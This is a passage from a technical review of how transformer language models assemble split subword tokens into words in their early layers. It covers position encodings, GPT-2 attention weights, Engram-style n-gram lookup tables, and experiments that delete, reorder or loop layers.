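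These relays fit the stepwise merging that Mehta and colleagues observed in several languages. The patching results don't show whether a middle position usually holds a merged part, such as "Lay" in "Layla", or only a copy of the earlier tokens.

### Rotary and learned positions

The two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but at different depths. The method each model uses to represent position accounted for the difference, while width, number of layers and training data didn't.

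GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, so it has to learn from examples that position 7 comes right after position 6. Llama 2 uses rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

$$(q_iR_i)(k_jR_j)^{T} = q_i\,R_{i-j}\,k_j^{T},$$

and position enters the score only through the distance $i-j$. BLOOM, a multilingual model, uses a third method called ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty that grows with distance.

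The table gives the layer by which the last piece had closed 80% of the gap, using the paper's numbering from zero.

| Position method | Models | Gap closed by the second layer, two pieces | 80% layer, two pieces | 80% layer, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Llama 2-7B, Gemma-2-2B, three Pythia models | 52–83% | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 51% | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo, two OPT models | 2–26% | 5–10 | 11–17 |

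Busigin and Pinter report that models with relative position encodings take one to five layers to reach the threshold, and those with learned absolute ones take five to ten. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are especially useful to compare because they share a tokenizer and training data. GPT-J, which uses rotary encodings, reached the threshold at Layer 1, and GPT-Neo, which uses learned ones, reached it at Layer 5. GPT-J is more than four times as large, but size can't explain the overall pattern. The smallest rotary model, with 410 million parameters, reached the threshold at Layer 3, while an OPT model with 6.7 billion reached it at Layer 10.

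This is still a correlation across existing models, and the learned-position models come from only three families. Training two copies of one model that differ only in how they represent position would be a cleaner test.

The process is also less clearly early for longer words. Busigin and Pinter's figure of 6% to 30% of the layers fits words split into two pieces. For words split into four, every model without rotary positions needed at least 38% of its layers, and BLOOM needed 60%, so in these models the joining continues well into the middle of the network.

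Busigin and Pinter suggest, without testing it, that a head with access to relative position can focus sharply on the previous token and fetch its information in one step, while a model with absolute positions must first work out which tokens are adjacent. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) offers some support. It proves that a rotary head can concentrate its attention on the previous token as sharply as one likes, up to a fixed text length, and it finds such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. That head relies on the coordinates that rotate fastest, by one radian per token, which makes even neighbouring positions easy to tell apart. The paper also proves that a head can't do this in a model with no position information, but that doesn't show that learned positions would prevent it.

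Models that share the two-stage pattern may also differ in what they combine. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran the two pieces of a word through a model separately and added the resulting vectors. They tested whether a single rotation, fitted on 2,745 words, could match these sums to the vectors of the intact words. The rotation worked well at most depths in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, and until the late layers in Falcon and Qwen2.5. In two Llama 3 models, it worked moderately well at the embedding but failed almost immediately afterward. When the Llama models processed both pieces together, the match became good in their middle layers. The separate runs can't show how a model joins pieces, because it never processes them together. But they suggest that in some models a plain sum already gives much of the whole word's representation,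 while Llama depends more on the pieces interacting.

### What GPT-2's weights show

Kamoda and colleagues studied how a head finds the right piece in a long text, which the patching experiments leave largely unexplained. They analyzed the weights of GPT-2 Small, starting with the first layer's QK circuit.

In GPT-2, each first-layer vector is a token embedding plus a position vector, divided by its standard deviation: $(e_i + p_i)/\sigma_i$. The query also includes a learned constant, which contributes a fixed vector $b$. (The constant in the key has no effect, because it changes all the scores for a given query equally and the softmax ignores that.) Writing $W$ for the QK matrix and multiplying out gives six terms:

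$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{\frac{e_iWe_j^{T}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{\text{two tokens}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_iWp_j^{T}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{\text{two positions}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_iWe_j^{T}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{e_iWp_j^{T}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{\text{mixed}} + \underbrace{\frac{b\,e_j^{T}}{\sigma_j}}_{\text{earlier token}} + \underbrace{\frac{b\,p_j^{T}}{\sigma_j}}_{\text{earlier position}}.$$

Head 7 matched "iens" with " sap" and " Jackson" with first names through the two-token term. When the current token was "tarian", head 4 gave its highest score in the whole vocabulary to "Liber", the token that precedes it in "Libertarian".

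Other heads in the layer work differently. In head 1, the two-token term is highest when the two tokens are identical, which would not help find the "Liber" before "tarian".

Both position terms favour nearby tokens. The earlier-position term rises almost steadily through the text, and because a token cannot attend to later ones, the highest value available to it is close by. The two-position term rises and falls in waves but is also high for near neighbours. Kamoda and colleagues checked the two terms' combined prediction on real text. At position 500, head 7 attended to the nearest tokens much as predicted. Head 1 did not, because its token term outweighs its position terms.

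To check whether they had missed anything, the researchers removed each term in turn and measured how much the attention pattern changed. Removing the mixed terms changed it least. Removing the earlier-token term changed it considerably, and in head 7 that term had a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency. This head therefore tends to attend more to rare tokens, regardless of the current token.

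Patching results for the larger GPT-2 Large and XL suggest that most of the joining happens after the first layer, and none of the evidence above shows otherwise. In these models, the last piece had closed only 2.3% of the gap by the end of the second layer, and it didn't reach 80% until the eighth (Layer 7). A head can attend to "Liber" without copying enough about it for later layers to recognise "Libertarian". GPT-2 Small wasn't among the twelve models, so it may behave differently.

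The test itself may make joining look slower in GPT-2 than it is on a full page. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2's first position has an unusually large standard deviation. When a head's score for that position is negative, dividing by this standard deviation brings the score closer to zero, so the first position can score higher than its neighbours. In a long text, the nearby tokens score higher than the first position. Busigin and Pinter's inputs have only three tokens, and the first is an opening marker that could draw attention away from the first piece of the word, though neither study tested this.

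Busigin and Pinter also used a probe to examine ordinary sentences. It measured how far a vector from the third layer of Llama 2-7B pointed in the direction that separates the best fifth of splits from the worst fifth. The probe ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time on isolated words, and 91% of the time when the same direction was applied to new words inside Wikipedia sentences. Leaving out the middle three fifths made the task easier, but the result suggests that their findings on isolated words also hold in running text, at least in Llama.

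### Rare words, names and other languages

All the patching experiments used English words that also exist as single tokens, because measuring canonicity requires comparing a split word with its single-token form. The words for which joining matters most, such as technical terms, rare words and many names, have no single-token form.

It is hard to predict how those words would differ. The tokenizer normally keeps "poor" whole, so a model is rarely trained on it as "po" + "or". A word like "Libertarian" is split into the same pieces nearly every time. Familiar pieces should be easier to join, but a rare word gives the model fewer chances to learn what its pieces mean together.

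Some of the other causal evidence has the same limitation. The MLP ablations by Kaplan and colleagues also used words that have their own tokens. Splitting itself lowered accuracy there, as the model named the capitals of 95% of countries when the names were intact and 88% when they were split. Their repetition test did include words that the tokenizer normally splits, but it shows only that the model can recover the word from the vector, not which components built the vector.

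Yang and colleagues fed models text one letter at a time and likewise looked for words and word parts that exist as tokens. When they blocked attention among the letters of each token from an early layer onwards, the models answered many more questions wrongly. Blocking it only from later layers did much less harm. As they define it, the block also stops each letter from attending to itself, so some of the damage may be unrelated to joining the letters. Long tokens were harder to recover, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, which recovered 86% of two-letter tokens but only 39% of those with five or more letters.

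*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) shows that a model can reproduce many names from the vector at their last token. The researchers trained a short prompt, itself a vector, to make the model write out the name from that vector. Their best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. Given the last vector of an arbitrary three-token sequence, the model reproduced only 9% of the sequences, so it must treat names differently from other strings of tokens. Success depended more on how often a name occurred in a large training corpus than on how many tokens it had.

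Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token doesn't generally store the whole name. When the model could also see the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of names, presumably by copying. Their measure is strict, because writing "New York City" for "NYC" counts as a failure, and many of the wrong answers were close in meaning. A vector could identify a name well enough for later layers to use it without containing its exact spelling. The best results came from the middle layers, which are later than those where Busigin and Pinter found most of the joining in Llama. As with Kaplan and colleagues' tests, that may show when a name becomes easiest to read out rather than when the model first assembles it.

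Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on five languages. Their tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language but still split many Arabic words into small fragments. In the circuits they traced, the layers up to layer 3 mostly reassembled those words. When the tokenizer kept words intact, the first layer sometimes already linked words with the same meaning in different languages. This suggests that early layers can start processing meaning sooner when they don't have to join fragments first. However, the Arabic evidence comes from a few example graphs, and cross-layer transcoders can make a computation appear earlier than it happens.

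## Replacing early word-building with a lookup table

If early layers rebuild the same words and names every time they occur, a model that could look them up should be able to use some of those layers for other work. In January 2026, Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built a model on this reasoning. Their paper, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describes Engram, a table of vectors for short token sequences that is trained together with the rest of the transformer. They argue that a model that spends several layers recognising "Diana, Princess of Wales" is using a lot of computation to rebuild something it could have stored. They therefore predict that the table will help by making some of the early layers' work unnecessary.

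### From the last few tokens to a stored vector

Only a few layers contain Engram. There, it goes through the same steps at every position:

1. It merges equivalent tokens. "Apple" and " apple" are separate entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary, but Engram gives them the same number because they differ only in capitals and spacing. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this removes 23% of the entries.
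2. It takes the last two and the last three merged tokens. If the text is "The Libertarian" and the current token is "arian", these are "libert" + "arian" and "the" + "libert" + "arian".
3. It hashes each sequence, which means turning it into a row number by fixed arithmetic. About 99,000 merged tokens can form almost 10 billion pairs, so most sequences can't have a row of their own. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table. Two sequences that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the others.
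4. It retrieves the 16 rows and joins them end to end into one vector, $e_t$.
5. It computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the retrieved vector fits the context.
6. It multiplies the retrieved content by the gate and adds the result to the residual stream, just before the layer's attention step.

The first four steps depend only on the tokens, so "the bank" retrieves the same rows in a story about a river as in one about money. Context enters through the gate:

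$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h_t)\cdot\text{norm}(e_tW_K)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha_t\,e_tW_V.$$

Here $h_t$ is the stream vector, $d$ is its width, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Apart from learned scales, normalization gives both vectors length $\sqrt d$, so the fraction equals $\sqrt d$ times the cosine between them. With a width of 2,560, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, while −0.05 gives 0.07. A slight agreement with the context is thus enough to let the stored vector through. (The equation leaves out a small step that mixes in results from a few earlier positions, which Cheng and colleagues found makes little difference. Their model also keeps four parallel residual streams, each with its own gate.)

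For "Libertarian", the table can supply a vector for the whole word at the token "arian" without any attention head copying information from "Libert". It can't do this for words of more than three tokens, such as "northeastern" in Llama 2's tokenizer, because its lookup uses only the last three tokens.

### The same budget with and without a table

Cheng and colleagues took parameters from the MLPs to make room for the tables without enlarging the model. Their baseline is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The router chooses from 72 experts per layer in the baseline and 55 in the Engram model. The parameters saved went into tables at layers 2 and 15, which hold 5.7 billion parameters in total. Both models have 30 layers and 26.7 billion parameters, with 3.8 billion active for any one token. Both trained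 on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

| Test | Subject | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | difficult reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MMLU | knowledge of many academic subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| CCPM | classical Chinese poetry | 79.6 | 87.1 |
| TriviaQA | general facts | 48.8 | 50.7 |
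| PopQA | facts about often obscure people and works | 19.2 | 19.4 |

(In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues give the MMLU gain as 3.4 points. In their results, that is the gain on a related test, MMLU-Redux, and the gain on MMLU itself is 3.0.)

The table helped more with reasoning than with facts, although a table of fixed phrases might seem better suited to facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table freeing early layers for harder work. The benchmark scores also fit the explanation that the table frees storage in the experts. If it holds many of the facts that the experts would otherwise have to store, the experts can specialise in other things, even if the early layers join words exactly as before.

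The table works only as a supplement. In a series of models with about 10 billion parameters, moving roughly a fifth of the inactive parameters from experts to tables lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Moving much more raised the loss again.

Cheng and colleagues also expected attention heads to have more capacity for distant text once the table handled local patterns. They chose an earlier version of the Engram model whose loss matched the baseline's, then trained both models further on long documents and asked them to find several facts hidden in a long text. The Engram model still scored 97.0%, compared with 84.2% for the baseline. This fits their expectation, but the test didn't measure what the attention heads were doing.

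### Layer 5 looks like layer 12

The evidence about depth comes from the logit lens, which Cheng and colleagues applied to both models layer by layer. The Engram model's readings were closer to its final prediction than the baseline's were, especially in the early layers. This could happen even if the table took over none of those layers' work. A table of short sequences is well suited to storing which token usually comes next. An entry for "Princess of" could directly raise the score of "Wales", which would improve the early readings whatever the early layers were doing.

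For a second comparison, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same geometry. One runs the same inputs through both models and calculates, within each model, how similar every input's vector is to every other's. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match, even if one set of vectors is a rotated version of the other. For each layer $j$ of the Engram model, they took the five most similar baseline layers $I_j$ and averaged their numbers, weighted by the similarity $S_{ij}$:

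$$a_j=\frac{\sum_{i\in I_j}S_{ij}\,i}{\sum_{i\in I_j}S_{ij}}.$$

For layer 5 of the Engram model, the result was about 12. The averaging exaggerates the shift in the first two layers, because even when a model is compared with itself, there are no layers below the first to balance those above, but it can't explain a shift of seven layers at layer 5.

But Cheng and colleagues took the vectors at the last token of named entities, where the lookup table can help most. The shift is therefore good evidence that a representation of the name is available earlier. It doesn't show their larger claim, that the model then uses the layers in between for something else, because similarity between layers is a correlation, and stored facts about a name could also make an early vector resemble a deeper one.

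Cheng and colleagues came closer to an experiment by moving the table between layers. They added a table with 1.6 billion parameters to a 12-layer model with 3 billion parameters, trying one layer at a time. Layer 2 was best, with a loss of 1.770, compared with 1.808 without a table. Layer 1 was worse, and the benefit shrank as they moved the table deeper than layer 2. Splitting the table between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly, to 1.768. The gain over the baseline partly reflects the additional parameters, but the comparison between positions is fair because the table's size stayed the same.

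Cheng and colleagues explain the result as a compromise. The table has to come early enough to replace work the layers would otherwise do, but after the first attention step, because before then the gate has no context to use. Layer 2 is also where Busigin and Pinter found that attention combines a word's pieces in Llama 2-7B, so a table there comes just before the model would combine them itself.

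*FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a different best position. It tested a modified table in a 24-layer model and got the best overall results from a single table at layer 12. A model has normally done most of its word-building by then, so a table there can replace little of that work. The design differs from Engram's in several ways, and the position was chosen partly for how well the model found facts in long texts. Still, the result shows that a lookup table can be useful without replacing early word-building.

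### What fails when the table is switched off

Cheng and colleagues also set only the table's output to zero in the trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level, with TriviaQA the lowest. Scores on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the passage, stayed at 81% to 93% of their original level. An ablation like this can also damage the model more generally, so Cheng and colleagues concentrate on these two kinds of test, where the contrast was clearest.

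The contrast is hard to explain if the table mainly builds words. Passages also contain words and names split into pieces, and a model that could no longer join the pieces should struggle to read. Perhaps the reading tests require little joining. Otherwise, the remaining layers must still be able to join most words without the table, which means the table hasn't replaced word-building in those layers.

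The released model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also depends on its tables for facts. It has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram tables, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). When Chen, Li and colleagues set the tables to zero in *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the model's PopQA score fell 36.8 points from about 52. Its answers were still well formed, but their facts were wrong.

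Chen and colleagues also recorded the gates to find out which lookups matter most. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers". The same pattern held across 4,000 questions. In one layer, rows that occurred more than 1,000 times in a sample of text accounted for 32% of the lookups of token pairs but less than 4% of their estimated importance, which combines the gate with the size of the stored vector. If the table's main benefit were to save layers from rebuilding common phrases, one would expect these rows to have a larger share of the importance than of the lookups.

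Yet "Pianoplayers" is a rare split word, so a large gate there could mean that the table is supplying the identity of the title, facts about it, or both. When Chen and colleagues compressed the table to about one bit per number, the model named Ellen Gilchrist as the author instead of Anthony Burgess. The compression could have removed the information that identifies the title or the fact about its author. Geva and colleagues' work on ordinary models left a similar ambiguity, because the early layers of those models both identify a name and add associations to it.

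Activation patching could help separate the two. A researcher could block the last piece of a split word from attending to the earlier pieces in the early layers, both in a model with a table and in a matched model without one. If the table has taken over joining the pieces, blocking this attention should damage the late vector for the whole word much less in the model with the table. Using ordinary split words with no obscure facts attached would keep factual knowledge from affecting the result.

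### One layer fewer

If a lookup table can replace some layers, a model with the table should perform as well with one layer fewer. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lngram* with a variant that looks up sequences of symbols computed from the model's own vectors instead of sequences of tokens. Their 24-layer baseline averaged 51.5% on five tests. With the lookup module, a 23-layer model averaged 52.1% and a 24-layer model 52.9%.

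The shorter model thus did better than the baseline despite having fewer parameters. But it scored lower on two of the five tests, MMLU and PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning), and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the module can't fully replace deep computation. The drop on MMLU, from 24.4% to 23.0%, is weak evidence for this, since both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options.

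The larger problem is that they don't report a 23-layer model without the module. Their figures show that adding the module to a 24-layer model raises the score by 1.4 points, and that removing a layer from the model with the module lowers it by 0.8. The module therefore adds more than one layer does on these tests. But an extra component that did something different from the missing layer could produce the same numbers. Zheng and colleagues also compared layers with CKA and found a shift of two to three layers, mostly in the middle of the network. Engram's shift was much larger, at seven layers, though the models and inputs differed.

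### Smaller gains elsewhere

Three groups trained their own versions of Engram to compare with new designs. Each group used a different set of tests, so the averages can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Parameters without the table | Training tokens | Average without table | Average with Engram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 2 billion | 35 billion | 51.5 | 52.3 |
| Cheng, Guan and colleagues | 2.8 billion | 100 billion | 52.0 | 52.4 |
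| Cheng, Guan and colleagues | 0.92 billion | 50 billion | 45.6 | 45.0 |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues | 1 billion | 120 billion | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues | 0.34 billion | 30 billion | 48.1 | 49.1 |

The second and third rows come from *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026). All these gains are much smaller than the three to five points DeepSeek reports on its main tests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues also failed to reproduce the advantage on long texts. On their hardest retrieval test, Engram lowered accuracy from 25.7% to 16.6% in the larger model and from 22.1% to 15.0% in the smaller one. Scale may explain much of the difference, because DeepSeek's models and lookup tables were far larger. The three groups also had less reason to tune Engram than their own designs, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues placed lookup modules at layers 10 and 12 by default instead of near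 the input.

Cheng, Guan and colleagues' own design provides better evidence for the word-building view. They ran millions of common two- to four-token sequences through a larger pretrained model, saved the vector at each sequence's last token, and gave these frozen vectors to a smaller model instead of having it learn a table from scratch. This raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's average to 53.9. Vectors from around layer 6 of the larger model helped most, while those from deeper layers could increase the loss. So a fairly early layer holds phrase vectors that another model can use, even when they are computed without surrounding text. But the larger model was trained on much more data, so its vectors probably carry knowledge as well as word identity.

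A table can also contribute almost nothing. In *Think Twice* (2026), Giulianno Vollmer describes training Metis-1.6 Logos, which has 10.2 billion parameters and a further 1.8 billion in an n-gram table. During training, the table's gates closed almost entirely, to averages between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the table changed the loss by less than 0.001.

Vollmer suggests two reasons. Most of the model's layers, including the first two, are Mamba-2 layers, which contain short convolutions that combine each token with the three before it. The model may therefore already have handled local sequences by the time it used the table. Hash collisions may also have made the retrieved vectors too noisy. Neither explanation has been tested, and a mistake in the training code kept the intended optimizer from running.

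The gate's design may be the problem. In Engram, the gate compares the context with the retrieved vector, so it can reject an entry that doesn't fit. Metis computes its gate from the context alone, which gives it no way to distinguish a useful entry from the product of a collision, so keeping the gate shut may have been the model's best option.

### Tables in released models

Engram-style tables have nevertheless spread quickly. Like the research model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has them in layers 2 and 15, but it also looks up sequences of four tokens and leaves out the convolution. The Qwen team at Alibaba added a 51-billion-parameter table to the second layer of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose main network has 125 billion parameters. The table covers sequences of two and three tokens. It doesn't merge equivalent tokens, although Cheng and colleagues found that merging them was one of the three steps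 that mattered most.

The Qwen model casts doubt on one of Vollmer's explanations. Its first three layers also contain short convolutions, but it still benefits from a table. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that larger n-gram vocabularies kept lowering the loss, although scores on other tests levelled off.

Companies have a practical reason to use these tables whether or not they relieve early layers. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a server can keep the table in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than memory on the AI chip, and fetch rows in advance. When Cheng and colleagues attached a 100-billion-parameter table to an 8-billion-parameter model this way, the model ran only 2.8% slower. The server can fetch the rows while the first layer runs, which makes the second layer a convenient place for a table. The Qwen team found no depth consistently best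 and chose the second layer for this convenience. Both companies' decision to put a table there is therefore weak evidence about where models build words.

### Tables that can't join tokens

At least part of the benefit of lookup tables doesn't come from joining tokens, since some tables help even though they store nothing about sequences. Google's Gemma 3n has a table with a separate vector for each token at each layer, and a design called STEM replaces one of the MLP's matrix products with a per-token lookup. In both, the lookup for "arian" is the same whether or not it follows "Libert". LongCat-Flash-Lite does look up sequences, but adds the result before the first layer, where no context is available. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues removed single-token entries from their table, every score got worse, and accuracy on the hardest retrieval test fell from 58.3% to 23.0%. Adding single-token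 entries to Engram had mixed effects.

The benefit of a lookup table may not always depend on its stored contents. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) reports that, in a model that generates images, the learned table added only a little to the benefit of the gated pathway around it. The contents probably matter more in language models, given that images have no split words and given the collapse on factual questions. Still, a language model trained with random, frozen table entries would be a useful control.

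Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *NGM*, do without a learned table altogether. Their method averages the model's existing embeddings for the last $n$ tokens and adds the average to the stream of an already trained model, in proportion to how well the two agree:

$$g_{t,n}=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}e_{t-k},\qquad h_t\leftarrow h_t+\lambda\sum_n\max\big(0,\cos(h_t,g_{t,n})\big)\,g_{t,n}.$$

Here $e_{t-k}$ is an ordinary token embedding and $\lambda$ is a fixed scale. Across six models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the average score on ten tests rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points. The average of the embeddings for "Libert" and "arian" is the same in either order and contains no information about libertarians beyond what is in the two embeddings, so Qu and colleagues' method can't be retrieving stored words. It may instead resupply later layers with the identities of recent tokens, which would fit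 the view that token identity remains useful well beyond the early layers.

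## Deleting, swapping and reusing layers

The best layer for a lookup table differs between models, which suggests that different layers can do the same job. Researchers can test this more directly by removing a layer, swapping the order of two layers, or building a model that runs the same few layers many times. If each layer had one fixed job that the next layer relied on, most of these changes should ruin the model's predictions.

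### Removing and reordering layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* reports such experiments on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. To delete a layer, the researchers set its output to zero. To swap two neighbouring layers, they ran the later one first. They did not retrain the models, and they measured how often the altered model's top prediction matched the original's.

The models kept 72% to 95% of their top predictions. Middle layers mattered least, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, leaving predictions spread thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

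The residual stream's additive form helps explain this pattern. Let $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ be what two neighbouring layers add when the stream is $x$. The three versions of the model produce

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{original:}\quad & x + A(x) + B\big(x + A(x)\big)\\
\text{swapped:}\quad & x + B(x) + A\big(x + B(x)\big)\\
\text{first layer deleted:}\quad & x + B(x).
\end{aligned}$$

After a swap, both layers still contribute to the sum. The only change is that $A$ now reads $B$'s output, instead of $B$ reading $A$'s. If neither layer depends much on the other's output, the result is almost the same. Deleting $A$ also removes $A(x)$ from the sum, so it should usually do more harm than swapping, as the experiments found.

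The paper suggests that training uses the stream to build many shallow, parallel sub-networks that support the same prediction. But the number of paths alone can't explain the robustness. In the path expansion, a model with twelve layers of twelve heads and no MLPs loses 12 of every 13 paths when one layer is deleted. If its predictions stay largely the same, most of the lost paths must have contributed little or duplicated others.

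### Why the first layer is a special case

The same algebra implies that removing early layers should be disruptive, whatever those layers compute. Suppose that every layer's output were as large as the embedding. The first layer would then supply half of the second layer's input, while the 24th layer would supply only a twenty-fifth of the next layer's input. Removing the first layer would therefore give every later layer unfamiliar input, so even a first layer that only rescaled each embedding could be just as hard to remove.

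Catastrophic damage therefore shows that later layers depend on the first one, but not that its work is lexical. The paper's own interpretation points the same way. It treats the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token, and places the joining of tokens immediately afterwards. A layer that saw only the current token could not join "Libert" to "arian", so on this account the most dramatic result in the study isn't evidence about joining at all. (The description is also too strong for GPT-2 Small, given Gibson's context-sensitive neurons in its first layer.)

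A more informative experiment would delete an early layer and compare how much predictions worsen after split words and after single-token words. If the layer mainly joins pieces, predictions should worsen much more after split words. Busigin and Pinter's MLP ablations on split words come closer to this experiment than whole-layer deletion does.

### Four stages

The uneven damage led the researchers to propose that models go through four stages. They looked for signs of these stages in sixteen models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

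| Stage | Proposed work | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | join nearby tokens into words and names | severe damage from deletion; attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | build features such as a word's meaning in context | probes improve, but the logit lens shows no confident prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | turn features into candidates for the next token | from about the midpoint, logit-lens readings approach the final prediction |
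| Residual sharpening | remove features and candidates that no longer fit | predictions narrow and MLP outputs grow |

Centred kernel alignment also showed blocks of neighbouring layers with similar representations, as one would expect if the work changed in stages.

Attention patterns provide more specific evidence for detokenization. The researchers measured how much attention each position paid to the 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens before it. Heads in early layers had a strong bias towards nearby tokens, which weakened with depth. The researchers then compared 16-token sequences that ended in a four-token word, such as "refurbishments", with sequences that did not. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 attended from the word's last token most strongly to its first, a pattern that did not appear in the other sequences.

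That head behaves as the word-building view predicts, but the averages are harder to interpret. Previous-token heads raise the averages whether or not any pieces need joining. An average across heads can also hide a few broad heads like those Gibson studied. Attention can also become less local in deep layers because many heads attend to the first token of the text when they have little to copy.

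The stages are also less distinct than the table suggests. According to the paper, their boundaries are approximate, several stages may occur in one layer, and individual tokens may follow different routes. A layer can therefore belong to the detokenization stage on average while some of its heads and neurons do other work.

### Layers that reinforce and layers that change

Another way to compare layers is by the direction of their updates relative to what the stream already holds. An update in the same direction reinforces existing content, one at right angles adds something new, and one in the opposite direction suppresses existing content. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, measured this mainly in Qwen3-8B while it solved school mathematics problems. The outer layers mostly reinforced existing content, while the middle layers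 made more updates that added something new or suppressed what was there.

They also scored individual attention heads. For each pair of heads, they recorded the size of both outputs at every step of a solution, then measured how much information the two series carried into the next step. They separated two kinds:

- *Preserved* information is present in either head alone, and remains so at the next step.
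- *Composed* information appears only when one looks at both heads together, and again remains so at the next step.

A head's score is its average composition with all other heads minus its average preservation. High-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers and low-scoring heads in the outer ones. Scores changed gradually with depth when only MLP outputs were included, and showed a clearer peak when attention was added.

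To see what the middle layers compose, Zhang and colleagues gave the model patterns such as ABBA in two separate vocabularies, for example "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained probes on each layer's update with one vocabulary and tested them on the other. The probes identified the pattern best in the middle layers, where the visible token's identity was harder to recover. This fits the idea that the middle layers handle relations that don't depend on particular words. But the probes read only what each layer adds to the residual stream, so a token's identity could be missing from the update and still be present in the stream.

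A more basic weakness of the head score is that it measures only the size of each head's output, so two heads could write entirely different content and still count as preserving the same information. Calling the outer layers "preserving" also fits awkwardly with detokenization, which changes the representation of a word's last piece. The scores come from steps in mathematical solutions, where split words may be uncommon, so they may reveal little about how early layers treat such words.

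In Gemma3-12B, removing the composing heads reduced accuracy most, removing random heads reduced it less, and removing the preserving heads had the smallest effect. Deleting a whole middle layer does comparatively little harm to next-token predictions. Two differences between the experiments may explain why removing the composing heads was so harmful. The first is that a mathematical solution requires many correct tokens in a row. If an altered model matched the original's top prediction 95% of the time, and its mismatches were independent, it would reproduce a 100-token solution exactly only 0.6% of the time. The second is that the researchers removed selected heads in growing numbers, rather than one layer. The small effect of removing the preserving heads also suggests that the catastrophic effect of losing the first layer doesn't come mainly from the heads that this score labels as preserving.

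### Running the same layers again

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* also tested repetition by running each layer in a block of five twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network made predictions more confident, and repeating layers 80–90% of the way through the network improved some benchmark scores.

Looped models are designed to run the same layers several times before producing a token, which saves memory because the model stores those weights only once. They are useful for testing whether stages depend on absolute depth, because the same layer works at several depths with the same weights.

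Looped models have two main designs. Ouro loops its entire stack, and its 2.6-billion-parameter version runs 48 layers four times. Huginn loops only a core of four layers, with two layers before it and two after it that run once. With 16 passes through the core, it performs $2 + 4\times16 + 2 = 68$ layer steps. Huginn also feeds the output of its opening layers back into the core on every pass. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) reports that, for models without experts, the full Huginn design outperformed Ouro's on all ten benchmarks. This result fits the idea that the work at the start and end of the model needs its own layers, but the repeated input and a separate starting state may also have helped.

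#### Stages in every pass

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied a smaller Ouro model, Huginn, a version of Llama converted to loop its middle layers, and a looped model called Parcae. To describe each layer, they measured how widely its heads spread their attention over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{mixing}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{-\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\log a_{ij}}{\log i}.$$

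The score is 0 if every position attends to a single token and 1 if attention is even over all the tokens so far.

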